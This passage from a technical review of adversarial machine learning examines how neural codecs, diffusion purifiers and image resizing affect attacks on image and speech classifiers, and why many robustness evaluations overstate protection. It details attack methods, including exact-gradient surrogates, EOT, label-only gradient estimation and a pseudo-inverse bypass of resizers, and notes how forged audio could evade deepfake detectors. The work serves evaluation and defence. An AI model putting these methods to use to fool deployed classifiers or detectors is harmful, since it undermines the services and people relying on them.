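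The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. Hyperprior is a low-distortion codec from 2018. CRDR is a newer codec with adjustable realism, which is set high here.

| Attack | Steps | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.73 | 61.72 |
| Naive PGD | 10 | 48.76 | 59.80 |
| PGD, true gradients | 10 | 78.84 | 35.88 |
| BPDA, identity | 10 | 10.94 | 56.36 |
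| BPDA, U-Net | 100 | 0.98 | 47.62 |
| Attack on the codec | 20 | 78.82 | 55.67 |

With Hyperprior, PGD using true gradients through the codec was a much weaker attack than naive PGD, which ignores the codec. Hyperprior gives almost no protection against PGD, but an evaluator who ran only the true-gradient attack would have concluded that it makes a classifier immune. The gap was even larger with a ViT, where accuracy was 7.47% under naive PGD and 80.51% under PGD with true gradients.

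The U-Net attack's advantage over the identity is harder to interpret because the listed settings give the U-Net attack ten times as many steps, which may account for some of the drop from 10.94% to 0.98%. The 5.19% for JPEG in the first section also comes from this longer attack.

### Where Hyperprior's gradient went

To find out whether Hyperprior's gradients contained any information, Räber and colleagues replaced them with random vectors and ran 400 steps on 5,000 images.

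| Budget | Hyperprior's own gradients | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.06% | 79.10% |
| 4/255 | 78.92% | 79.22% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% | 78.74% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% | 76.58% |

Accuracy without an attack was 79.20%. The codec's own gradients were no more useful to the attack than noise, and slightly less useful at the largest budget. This is gradient masking, and taking more steps can't help because the gradients don't give the attack a useful direction.

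The paper does not identify which part of the codec is responsible, but the quantiser is the most likely cause. Rounding would make the exact gradient zero, as it does in standard JPEG, so PGD would stay at its random starting point, and random noise of 4/255 hardly affects a ResNet-50. The other codecs in the experiment provided useful gradients, presumably because their code gives rounding an artificial nonzero gradient on the backward pass, which training requires anyway. If so, the "true" gradients of CRDR already include an approximation of the rounding step.

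A later test supports the view that Hyperprior itself is easy to attack through the codec. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) ran 40 steps of PGD through five codecs, including Hyperprior. At 8/255, average accuracy across the five was 0.4%, so accuracy with Hyperprior can't have been more than about 2%. The paper's code probably handled rounding differently.

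The two stand-ins worked on Hyperprior because the codec changes the image little. It lowered clean accuracy by only about two percentage points, and enough of the naive perturbation remained after compression to cause many errors. The classifier's gradient at the compressed image was therefore a good guide to the pixels the attacker should change.

CRDR reversed the ranking of the backward passes. It discards more and redraws the texture, so treating it as the identity gives the attacker poor directions. The U-Net did better than the identity, but even with 100 steps it was weaker than ten steps with the codec's own gradients. At 16/255, however, the U-Net was stronger, leaving 7.98% accuracy compared with 13.93% for the codec's own gradients. No single backward pass was best for both codecs, or even for one codec at every budget.

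### Realistic detail as protection

Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR is hard to attack because its outputs are realistic. They suggest that realistic outputs resemble the photographs the classifier was trained on, whereas it may misclassify blurred ones even without an attack. The decoder also adds plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, which may cover what is left of the adversarial pattern.

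The paper's best evidence comes from changing only the realism setting of one codec. This table gives accuracy on the 5,000-image subset under PGD through CRDR at 4/255.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism also raised accuracy without an attack, but that does not explain the whole gap. After 400 steps, the high-realism pipeline kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism one kept 17%. MRIC, another codec with adjustable realism, showed the same pattern, with 39.00% at high realism and 26.68% at low realism after ten steps.

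The usual ten-step test overstated the accuracy of the high-realism pipeline by 17 percentage points. At 4/255, the last 200 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so running the same attack for longer would probably not break the defence.

### Is it real robustness?

Räber and colleagues give two arguments that gradient masking doesn't explain CRDR's score. One is that PGD succeeds at large budgets, leaving only 1.30% accuracy at 16/255 after 400 steps. They conclude that the gradients work and that the higher accuracy at small budgets is genuine. The result rules out the complete masking seen with Hyperprior, but with partly masked gradients, PGD could still find one of the many adversarial examples at 16/255 and miss the few at 4/255.

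The other argument uses plots of the loss around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.3156 at high realism and 0.3343 at low realism, so realism does not seem to make the loss surface more jagged. For the classifier alone, the standard deviation was 0.0544, about a sixth as large. This suggests that both accuracy figures are somewhat too high, even if their order is right.

One of the paper's attacks also suggests that realism slightly masks the gradient. It targets the high-realism codec with gradients from the same codec at another realism setting. At 8/255, accuracy was 24.32% with the codec's own gradients and 21.18% with gradients from a much less realistic setting. This difference is small compared with the effect of realism itself. But against the low-realism codec, no other gradients worked better than its own.

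Realism may help within one codec, but it doesn't predict which of two codecs is harder to attack. HiFiC was trained for realism and has almost the same clean accuracy as high-realism CRDR, yet PGD through it reduced accuracy to 11.83% at 4/255, below ELIC (16.43%) and low-realism CRDR (16.30%), which both lack realism. ELIC also did better than HiFiC under PGD in *Human Aligned Compression*, where both used nearly the same number of bits per pixel, though HiFiC did better there under the CW attack. *Keep It Real* presents Hyperprior and HiFiC as a low-realism and high-realism pair, but Hyperprior's much higher clean accuracy suggests that it was also compressing far less.

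Räber and colleagues also tested a narrow range of attacks. Apart from the attack on the codec, all were untargeted PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an L-infinity budget, and they did not repeat them with other random seeds. Their default step was a quarter of the budget. Croce and Hein had traced many failures of PGD to this combination of a fixed step and cross-entropy. Liang and colleagues suggest that large steps are a particular problem with neural codecs, because adversarial regions seem to be thin and curved and a large step can overshoot them. An obvious next test of CRDR would be to use smaller steps with a different loss.

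Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven leading classifiers that already resist attacks. All eleven became less accurate, losing between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points without an attack and between 3.9 and 6.0 under PGD at 4/255. If realism removed adversarial patterns regardless of the classifier, these models should have gained accuracy too, or at least lost none. The researchers suggest that the codec discards features these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers are too closely fitted to clean images and PGD noise, but they leave the question open. In either case, a developer would do better to use one of these classifiers without the codec, since even the weakest kept 58% accuracy at 4/255 that way.

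The theory also predicts that the most realistic codecs, which use diffusion models, are the most robust. Räber and colleagues left these codecs out because they require so much computation. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis disputes the robustness of the related diffusion purifiers.

### Later work on neural codecs

Speech recognition has a close parallel to the Hyperprior result, except that there the identity was the misleading choice. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) places three neural audio codecs in front of two speech recognisers. These codecs replace each group of numbers from the encoder with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, then encode the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on.

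Without any codec, PGD with a budget of 0.005 on sound scaled from −1 to 1 raised the word error rate of the speech recogniser Whisper from about 5% to 77%. BPDA with the identity, averaged over slightly noisy copies, reached only about 7% against each neural codec, compared with 22% against the ordinary codec Opus and 59% against MP3. The attack's loss hardly changed during optimisation against the neural codecs, which suggests that the low error rates reflect a failing attack rather than robust codecs.

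Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries $e_j$ in the codebook. For an encoder output $r$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r-e_\ell\|^2/\tau)}.$$

Suppose a codebook has the entries 0 and 1, and let $r = 0.4$. The real codec outputs 0, and a small change to $r$ doesn't change that output. With $\tau = 1$, the weighted average of the entries is 0.45 and rises by about 0.005 when $r$ rises by 0.01, so the attacker has a nonzero gradient to use. With $\tau = 0.1$, the average is 0.12, which is much closer to the real output. The attack lowers $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, and the final test uses the real codec.

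This attack caused many more errors than the identity version when the codecs used few or a moderate number of codebooks. Under naive PGD, a moderate number had seemed safest, since using very few damaged the speech and using very many preserved the perturbation. That advantage largely disappeared under this attack, which overturned the recommendation to use a moderate number. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for $\tau$ throughout, so a tuned attack might do better.

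Liang and colleagues tried to repair neural codecs instead. Their defence slightly changes the received image before encoding, using one large gradient step that reduces both the file size and the difference between the codec's input and output. It needs no clean original, because a codec's task is to reproduce whatever image it receives. In the test where accuracy with five undefended codecs was 0.4%, the defence raised the average to 28.1% under BPDA with the identity.

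That figure could be too high for the same reason as the audio results. Liang and colleagues also ran a more exact attack in a different test, where the attacker tried to spoil the reconstructed image instead of the label. They differentiated through the defence's own gradient step, using a stand-in only for its sign and clipping operations. At 16/255, the reconstruction scored 25.00 decibels under this attack and 24.58 under the identity version, compared with 9.90 with no defence. The more exact gradient was again slightly less effective, though this time the defence improved the reconstruction under both attacks.

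Learned compression does not always remove more of a naive perturbation than older methods. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face photographs to 512 or 1,024 bytes and measured how much remained of an attack that did not take the codec into account. At 512 bytes and the larger perturbation budgets, the paper's own neural codecs removed the least. JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every setting. A codec trained to preserve the details that identify a face may also preserve an attack on those details.

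Keeping the codec secret may not protect against attacks either. According to *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), an overview of the field, perturbations crafted against one neural codec may also work on another whose design the attacker has never seen.

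## Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion purifier reconstructs an image in many small steps, rather than in one pass through a decoder as a neural codec does. It usually adds fresh noise at each step, so the attacker has to deal with randomness as well as a learned image model. Each step also runs a large neural network, which makes the purifier slow to use and even slower to attack.

### How DiffPure works

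A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a preprocessor called DiffPure. It first adds a moderate amount of noise to the input $x$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon.$$

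Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $t^*$ is the noise level on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. One step of size $h$ is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \beta h\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}x_t + s_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sqrt{\beta h}\;\xi.$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable, $\beta$ sets how fast the noise level changes, and $\xi$ is new noise. An ordinary classifier labels the final image without being retrained.

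On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to pixels scaled from −1 to 1. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is roughly five times the budget. Nie and colleagues also prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones.

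The two probably remain distinguishable at this noise level, which the theorem does not rule out. A perturbation that uses the full budget in all 3,072 values has a length of about 3.3 after this step, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.32. A network could therefore still detect the perturbation, and whether it survives depends on the denoiser. More noise would hide the perturbation better, but it would also hide more of the object. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.03% at $t^* = 0.075$ to 89.02% at $t^* = 0.1$.

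DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 against AutoAttack combined with EOT, which used 20 random samples per gradient. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra training data, kept 65.24% under AutoAttack. DiffPure's figure comes from 512 images.

When Nie and colleagues removed the random noise from the backward run, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%. They suggest that randomness strengthens the defence. It may instead only weaken the attack, and their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

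### Gradients through a long computation

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles that had caused general-purpose attacks on diffusion purifiers to fail: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Memory use is high because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every diffusion step. Earlier work on purification avoided this memory problem by testing only black-box attacks or attacks that used approximate gradients.

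Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*, which starts from only the final image. It solves a second equation in the opposite direction, reconstructing the intermediate images and propagating the gradient back through them. Its memory use does not grow with the number of purification steps.

The reconstruction is exact only in the limit of very small steps. Suppose one step replaces a value $z$ with $z - 0.2z^2$. Starting from 1, it gives 0.8, and the exact slope is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Using only the 0.8, a simple adjoint solver reconstructs the starting value as $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.928$ instead of 1, and computes the slope as $1 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ instead of 0.6. Over many steps, such errors can build up until the gradient no longer points in a useful direction.

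### A shorter purifier for the attacker

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Their attack differentiates directly through a surrogate that takes few steps and so fits in memory, and the attack is then tested against the full defence. The surrogate uses the same network, so it closely approximates the full purifier.

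The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Identity | Nie and colleagues | 81.40% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | Adjoint | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |

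PGD looked weaker than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients but was much stronger than it with the surrogate. An evaluator who chose the attack before improving the gradient would therefore have kept AutoAttack, the weaker attack. The identity approximation had broken many simple filters, but it was the least effective choice here. DiffPure, like the high-realism codec CRDR, redraws a lot of detail, so the identity poorly predicts how its output will change.

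The robust accuracy of other purifiers fell by even more. GDMP, which guides the diffusion model as it denoises, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with the surrogate. DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

The clearest example is SODEF, another defence without a diffusion model, which its designers had also tested with adjoint gradients. Without SODEF, the classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy. With SODEF, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, so the defence seemed to help by about four points. When the attack used exact gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, so SODEF made the classifier less robust.

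Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT and exact gradients when memory allows, and the surrogate otherwise. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) also considered the earlier tests of DiffPure too weak. They computed full gradients with checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate images and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. For 100 steps, an attacker could store every tenth image and rerun ten steps at a time, which takes more computation but avoids storing all 100 images at once.

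### One purification or several

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) cites *DiffBreak* (Kassis and two colleagues, 2025), along with Lee and Kim, for the finding that claims about random purifiers can be greatly overstated. This happens when an attack does not differentiate through the purifier or does not account for its randomness.

Even with correct gradients, the evaluator still has to decide how many random runs each attacked image gets. Suppose that independent purifications of one attacked image each lead to the correct label with probability $p$. The table gives the chance that the image counts as correctly classified under three criteria.

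| $p$ | One run | Ten runs, all correct | Majority of eleven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

If attackers can submit the same file ten times and need to succeed only once, as on a website that lets users retry rejected uploads, a single test run is far too lenient. If the system purifies each input eleven times and takes a vote, a single run can be too harsh or too lenient, depending on whether $p$ is above or below one half.

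A robust accuracy of 70%, averaged over many images with a single run each, could mean that 70% of the images are always classified correctly, or that every image is classified correctly 70% of the time. If each image were submitted ten times, the first system would classify 70% of the images correctly on every attempt, and the second only about 3%. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by saving the attacked images and purifying and classifying each one repeatedly.

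The attack in *DiffBreak* also limits perturbations differently. It looks for coarse patterns that keep the image perceptually similar to the original, instead of capping the change to each pixel. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran it with 100 steps and 20 samples on 64 images, the accuracy of a version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%. This figure is not comparable with the 46.84% above because the two attacks use different limits, but it suggests that coarse changes survive denoising particularly well, as they survive JPEG compression.

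### Four causes of a high score

These results point to four possible reasons for a purifier's high robust accuracy, and each needs its own check.

- The attack may use wrong gradients. Lee and Kim tested this by keeping PGD with EOT and changing only the gradient, which lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27.54 percentage points.
- The attack may use too few samples or steps. The evaluator can raise both until accuracy stops falling, although this does not help if the gradient is wrong.
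- The success criterion may be lenient. Repeated purifications of the saved files show how much the score depends on a single lucky run.
- The purifier may really remove the perturbation. This is the only cause that protects anyone, and it is what remains after the other checks.

Telling the attacker every random number in advance can test whether a purifier actually removes adversarial perturbations. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) quotes such results from Liu and colleagues. A diffusion purifier with 85.94% clean accuracy had 16.8% accuracy under this attack, and one with a less random reverse process had 4.98%. These purifiers therefore removed very few of the perturbations made for a known draw of the noise.

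The deployed system draws new noise for each input, and a real attacker can't know that noise, so the 16.8% figure does not apply to the deployed system. The figure shows that most of the remaining protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise, which an attacker can partly overcome with repeated attempts.

### The claims for TARO

Two papers from 2026 report much higher accuracy for purifiers that work by optimisation. Instead of running a diffusion model backwards once, they adjust the image repeatedly to make it look more natural to a trained denoiser. TARO asks the denoiser for two clean versions of the current image, one after adding a little noise, $u_f$, and one after adding more, $u_c$. It then moves the image towards

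$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

The heavily denoised $u_c$ should contain less of the attack, and the difference $u_f - u_c$ restores fine detail. In the main tests, $\gamma$ is 1.4, so TARO slightly exaggerates that detail. This version is called TARO-2, and a variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a network that has learned from adversarial examples what perturbations look like.

PurSAMERE searches near the input for an image that the denoiser can reconstruct well after noise is added. Its noise draws are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Its designers ran all the attacks below themselves, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

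| Defence | Attack | Steps | Samples per step | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARO-2 | BPDA with EOT | 50 | 15 | Stand-in | 88.90% |
| TARO-2 | PGD with EOT | 20 | 20 | One-step approximation | 88.27% |
| TARO-2-AA | PGD with EOT | 20 | 20 | One-step approximation | 86.91% |
| PurSAMERE | BPDA | 20 | 1 | Identity | 69.08% |
| PurSAMERE | BPDA | 200 | 1 | Identity | 67.9% |

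TARO adjusts the image 20 times, but these PGD attacks approximate the gradient of that whole sequence with a single step. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the full sequence, on 128 images. Under this attack, TARO-2's accuracy was 71.09%, about 17 percentage points lower than under the PGD attacks, and TARO-2-AA's was 87.50%. With so few images, each figure has a sampling error of several percentage points.

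Another of their results suggests that 88% is too high for TARO-2. Its accuracy was only 69.21% under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 2.3/255, well inside the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas explain that TARO has more trouble correcting L2 perturbations because they are smoother and more spread out. But an L-infinity attacker can use such perturbations too. Unless the L2 attack put much of its change into a few pixels, most of its adversarial examples should fit the larger L-infinity budget with little or no clipping, and the 20-step L-infinity attack missed many of them. In the same tables, DiffPure's accuracy is lower under the L-infinity attack (51.25%) than under the L2 attack (82.11%), as expected.

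This argument does not apply to TARO-2-AA, which kept 88.19% under the L2 attack and 90.10% under the *DiffBreak* attack that reduced DiffPure to zero. The obvious next test is PGD with EOT and full gradients, since Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure.

### An accidental identity

Wesego and Rooshenas also show how easily someone can get the gradient of such a purifier wrong. An optimising purifier repeats the update

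$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_k),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unnatural the image looks and $\eta$ is the step size. The Jacobian of one update is

$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(z_k),$$

so the attacker needs second derivatives. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, leaves these out by default. It treats $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_k)$ as a constant, and only $I$ remains. For plain gradient descent, an attack that seems to differentiate through the whole purifier is then the same as BPDA with the identity.

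They found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that optimises inside the image model CLIP. The reported accuracies of its two versions under AutoAttack at 8/255 were 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0.0% with the missing derivatives restored.

### The claims for PurSAMERE

PurSAMERE's evaluation uses the identity on purpose. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient is approximate and take up to 200 steps to compensate. More steps can average out noise but not a systematic error, and the small drop from 69.08% to 67.9% fits an attack that has run out of useful directions as well as it fits a robust purifier. (The first figure comes from the whole test set and the second from 1,000 images.)

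The effect of the search radius is ambiguous for the same reason. When the maximum L2 distance that PurSAMERE could move an image increased from 2 to 3, accuracy under attack rose from 48.17% to 69.08%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 85.68%. A larger radius lets the purifier undo more of a perturbation, but it also lets the output differ more from the input, which makes the identity a worse approximation of the purifier.

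Hoang and colleagues did not try exact gradients. They say that clipping, projection and iterative optimisation make the purifier hard to differentiate. But clipping and projection have usable derivatives almost everywhere, and attackers can differentiate through the optimisation if they keep the second derivatives. The main obstacle is computation, because the purifier computes two gradients at each of 232 noise levels.

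The comparison with other purifiers is also uneven, because DiffPure and ADBM probably faced a stronger attack than PurSAMERE did. The table lists 67.9% for PurSAMERE, 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM, which is Li and colleagues' own purifier. It labels the attacks on DiffPure and ADBM as BPDA with 200 steps and 20 samples, but those two numbers come from Li and colleagues, who attacked DiffPure with full gradients.

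PurSAMERE has a clear advantage for evaluators because its output never varies, so they don't need EOT or repeated runs. Hoang and colleagues say that attacking a deterministic purifier gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy, but an attack can give only an upper bound. Using a deterministic purifier removes the error that randomness adds to the score, but not the error in the gradient.

### Fake speech

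*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) reported a similar test of software that recognises synthetic voices. The attacker wants the detector to accept a fake recording as human. A purifier can accidentally help the attacker, because it may remove the faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on.

The DGAP method first purifies each recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. If the recording scores as much less human after light purification, DGAP purifies it strongly. Otherwise, it sends the original to the detector. The diffusion model works on a picture of the sound's frequencies over time.

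The aware attack combined EOT with BPDA, using the identity for the backward pass. It ran for 20 steps with eight samples per step and a budget of 0.005 on sound scaled from −1 to 1. Kayhan and Yan attacked 120 fake recordings and added 120 genuine ones to measure the *equal error rate*, which is the detector's error rate when its threshold is set so that it accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech. The table gives this rate for two detectors, and lower is better for the defender.

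| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17% | 23.33% |
| Quantisation | 16.67% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 23.33% | 14.17% |
| DiffPure | 26.67% | 14.17% |
| DGAP | 25.00% | 13.33% |

On AASIST, simple rounding did better than either diffusion method. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP's lead over DiffPure equals one recording in 120. The attack was also not very effective on RawGAT-ST without a defence, so any defence had little to prevent.

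In a separate test on more recordings, DGAP's equal error rates under a naive attack with the same budget were only 4.25% and 4.33%. The aware attack succeeded more often largely because it kept the change in the detector's score just below DGAP's threshold. DGAP strongly purified at least 93% of the recordings from naive attacks but only about a third of those from the aware attack.

Kayhan and Yan did not try exact gradients because of the cost, and they warn that more steps or samples might weaken DGAP further.

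### The cost of a full attack

An attack on DiffPure with 200 PGD steps, 20 samples per step and 100 denoising steps runs the diffusion network forwards 400,000 times per image and backwards about as many times. Evaluators can save computation without weakening the attack by testing fewer images. Simplifying the gradient or taking fewer samples and steps also saves computation, but weakens the attack.

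Evaluators can also calculate the error that comes from testing fewer images. With 128 images and accuracy near 71%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points in either direction. The wrong gradient inflated CLIPure's score by about 90 points, and that error would not have shown up in the error bars. If computing time is short, a full attack on 100 images is more useful than an identity attack on 10,000.

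If the attacks known today need a lot of computation for each adversarial example, producing many may not be worthwhile for someone who gains little from each one. That does not mean such examples are rare, and someone who needs to get only one forged recording past a detector may be happy to leave a computer running overnight. Based on DGAP's published running times, the 160 purifications in its aware attack take between 15 minutes and about two hours per recording against AASIST, if run one after another on a single graphics processor.

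The computation an attack needs can also fall suddenly. Lee and Kim's surrogate runs the network fewer times than the full purifier does, yet attacks using it found more adversarial examples than attacks using the adjoint method. The defender must purify every input, including the harmless ones. With AASIST, DGAP takes about eight seconds for an ordinary recording and 45 seconds for a suspicious one, and Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

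## Image services that crop, resize and compress

A company that classifies uploaded photographs will almost certainly crop, resize or compress them, but it is unlikely to run a slow diffusion purifier on each one. Cropping, resizing and compression are fast, and nobody intends them as a defence. An outside attacker has no access to gradients and can only upload an image, read the label that comes back and try again.

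### Estimating a gradient from labels

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a decision-based attack that estimates a gradient direction from labels alone. It shrinks a large change that already fools the model by repeating three steps:

1. Search along the line between the original and the current image for a point $x_k$ that lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.
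2. Add $B$ small random changes to $x_k$, one at a time, and ask for the label of each result. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the label is wrong, as the attacker wants, and $-1$ if it is right. Then compute

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_k+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where the $u_b$ are random directions of length 1 and $\delta$ is a small number.

3. Move along $\hat g$, shortening the step until the label is wrong, and return to the first step.

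At the boundary, roughly half of the random changes produce a wrong label. Adding those changes, subtracting the others and taking the average gives a direction that leads further into the wrong class. Away from the boundary, all the changes produce the same label, so the average contains only noise. The attack has no fixed budget. Its strength is measured by the distance between the original and final images, and a smaller distance means a stronger attack.

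The estimate $\hat g$ is rough. If the boundary is nearly flat and the image has $n$ values, with $n$ much larger than $B$, the cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is about $0.8\sqrt{B/n}$. This is 0.065 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and $B = 1{,}000$ queries. An image with more values needs more queries for the same accuracy, even if the classifier never receives the extra values.

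### Queries that change nothing

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) measures how much routine preprocessing hinders decision-based attacks. The experiments use a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 1,000 test images and 5,000 queries per image. The attacker knows nothing about the system at first and measures each change by its L2 norm in the original input space.

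Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest kind, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. When it shrinks an image from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224, it keeps fewer than 5% of them. A naive attacker who adds random noise to the large image therefore puts more than 95% of the noise on discarded pixels, where it can't affect the label. Some of that noise also remains in the gradient estimate $\hat g$, because averaging over a limited number of queries never cancels it completely.

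If the naive attack spreads its change evenly over all pixels, including those that preprocessing discards, the distance it needs grows with the square root of the number of pixels, here by a factor of 1024/224, or 4.57. Attacks on the model without preprocessing needed a mean distance of 3.6, so the naive attack should need about 16.5, which is what Sitawarin and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 8.2 for images of 512 by 512 pixels, where they measured 8.1, and 4.1 for a crop from 256 to 224 pixels, where they measured 4.2.

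In a targeted test with up to 50,000 queries per image, the naive attack stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never reached distances as small as the transform-aware attack's.

### Going around the preprocessor

The *bypassing attack* avoids the waste by uploading images that are already 224 by 224 pixels. A resizer that produces this size leaves them unchanged, so the attacker can run any decision-based attack directly in model space. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the original large photograph that makes the service shrink it to the adversarial image.

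Resizing is linear, so $t(x) = Mx$ for some matrix $M$. Let $v$ be the change that the attacker found in model space. The attacker wants the shortest $\delta$ with $M\delta = v$. Any candidate is the sum of two parts,

$$\delta = M^\top\lambda + r, \qquad Mr = 0.$$

These parts are at right angles, because $(M^\top\lambda)^\top r = \lambda^\top M r = 0$. So $r$ adds length without affecting the resized image, and the best choice is $r = 0$. Substituting the rest into $M\delta = v$ gives $\lambda = (MM^\top)^{-1}v$, and therefore

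$$\delta^\star = M^\top(MM^\top)^{-1}v = M^+v.$$

$M^+$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. The inverse exists as long as no output pixel is a combination of the others. Earlier work on image scaling solved a similar problem by step-by-step optimisation, which this formula makes unnecessary.

For nearest-neighbour resizing, each row of $M$ contains a single 1, so $MM^\top$ is the identity and $\delta^\star = M^\top v$. The attacker writes each change into the one pixel that the resizer reads and leaves the others unchanged, so the L2 length stays the same. On 1024 by 1024 pixel images, the attack needed an L2 length of 3.7, practically the same as the 3.6 needed against the bare model.

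Now suppose that the resizer averages blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels. Each row of $M$ has $k^2$ entries of $1/k^2$, so $MM^\top = I/k^2$ and

$$\delta^\star = k^2M^\top v, \qquad \|\delta^\star\|_2 = k\,\|v\|_2, \qquad \|\delta^\star\|_\infty = \|v\|_\infty.$$

Every pixel in a block changes by the same amount as the output pixel. If $k = 4$ and the output has to rise by 0.02, all sixteen pixels in the block rise by 0.02, so the L2 norm of the change is 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the output pixel. No other change that produces the same output has a smaller L-infinity norm, because an average can't rise by 0.02 unless at least one pixel rises by at least that much.

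The version of bilinear resizing that Sitawarin and colleagues tested lies between these cases. It takes a weighted average of four pixels, which would double the length if the weights were equal. The measured distance was 6.0, about 1.6 times the nearest-neighbour figure.

The formula doesn't account for the limits of a real image file. Raising a whole block by 0.02 may push its brightest pixels above the maximum, and the file can store only 256 levels per colour. The attacker has to adjust for both, so the attack may need a slightly larger change than the formula gives.

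### Budgets in the two spaces

An L2 budget in the original space therefore cannot be compared with one in model space unless the resizer is known. For example, if a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels is resized to 224 by 224 for the classifier, then $k = 4$. An L2 budget of 3 in the original space allows a change of up to 3 in model space if the resizer takes the nearest pixel, but only 0.75 if it averages blocks, so a robustness score for "L2 of 3" could describe either system.

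For these two resizers, an L-infinity budget allows the same maximum change in both spaces, but it doesn't measure how many pixels change. The attacker alters one pixel in sixteen with nearest-neighbour resizing and every pixel with averaging.

The same L2 distance means a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. On the bare model, 3.6 spread over a small image is a root-mean-square change of about 2.4 brightness levels out of 255. The naive attack's 16.5 is also about 2.4 levels, because its image has 21 times as many pixels. The naive perturbation is 4.6 times as long but no stronger per pixel, so comparing 16.5 with 3.6 is a poor guide to which perturbation a person would notice. Comparing 16.5 with 3.7 is fair because both measure changes to the same large photograph.

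### When the attacker cannot go around

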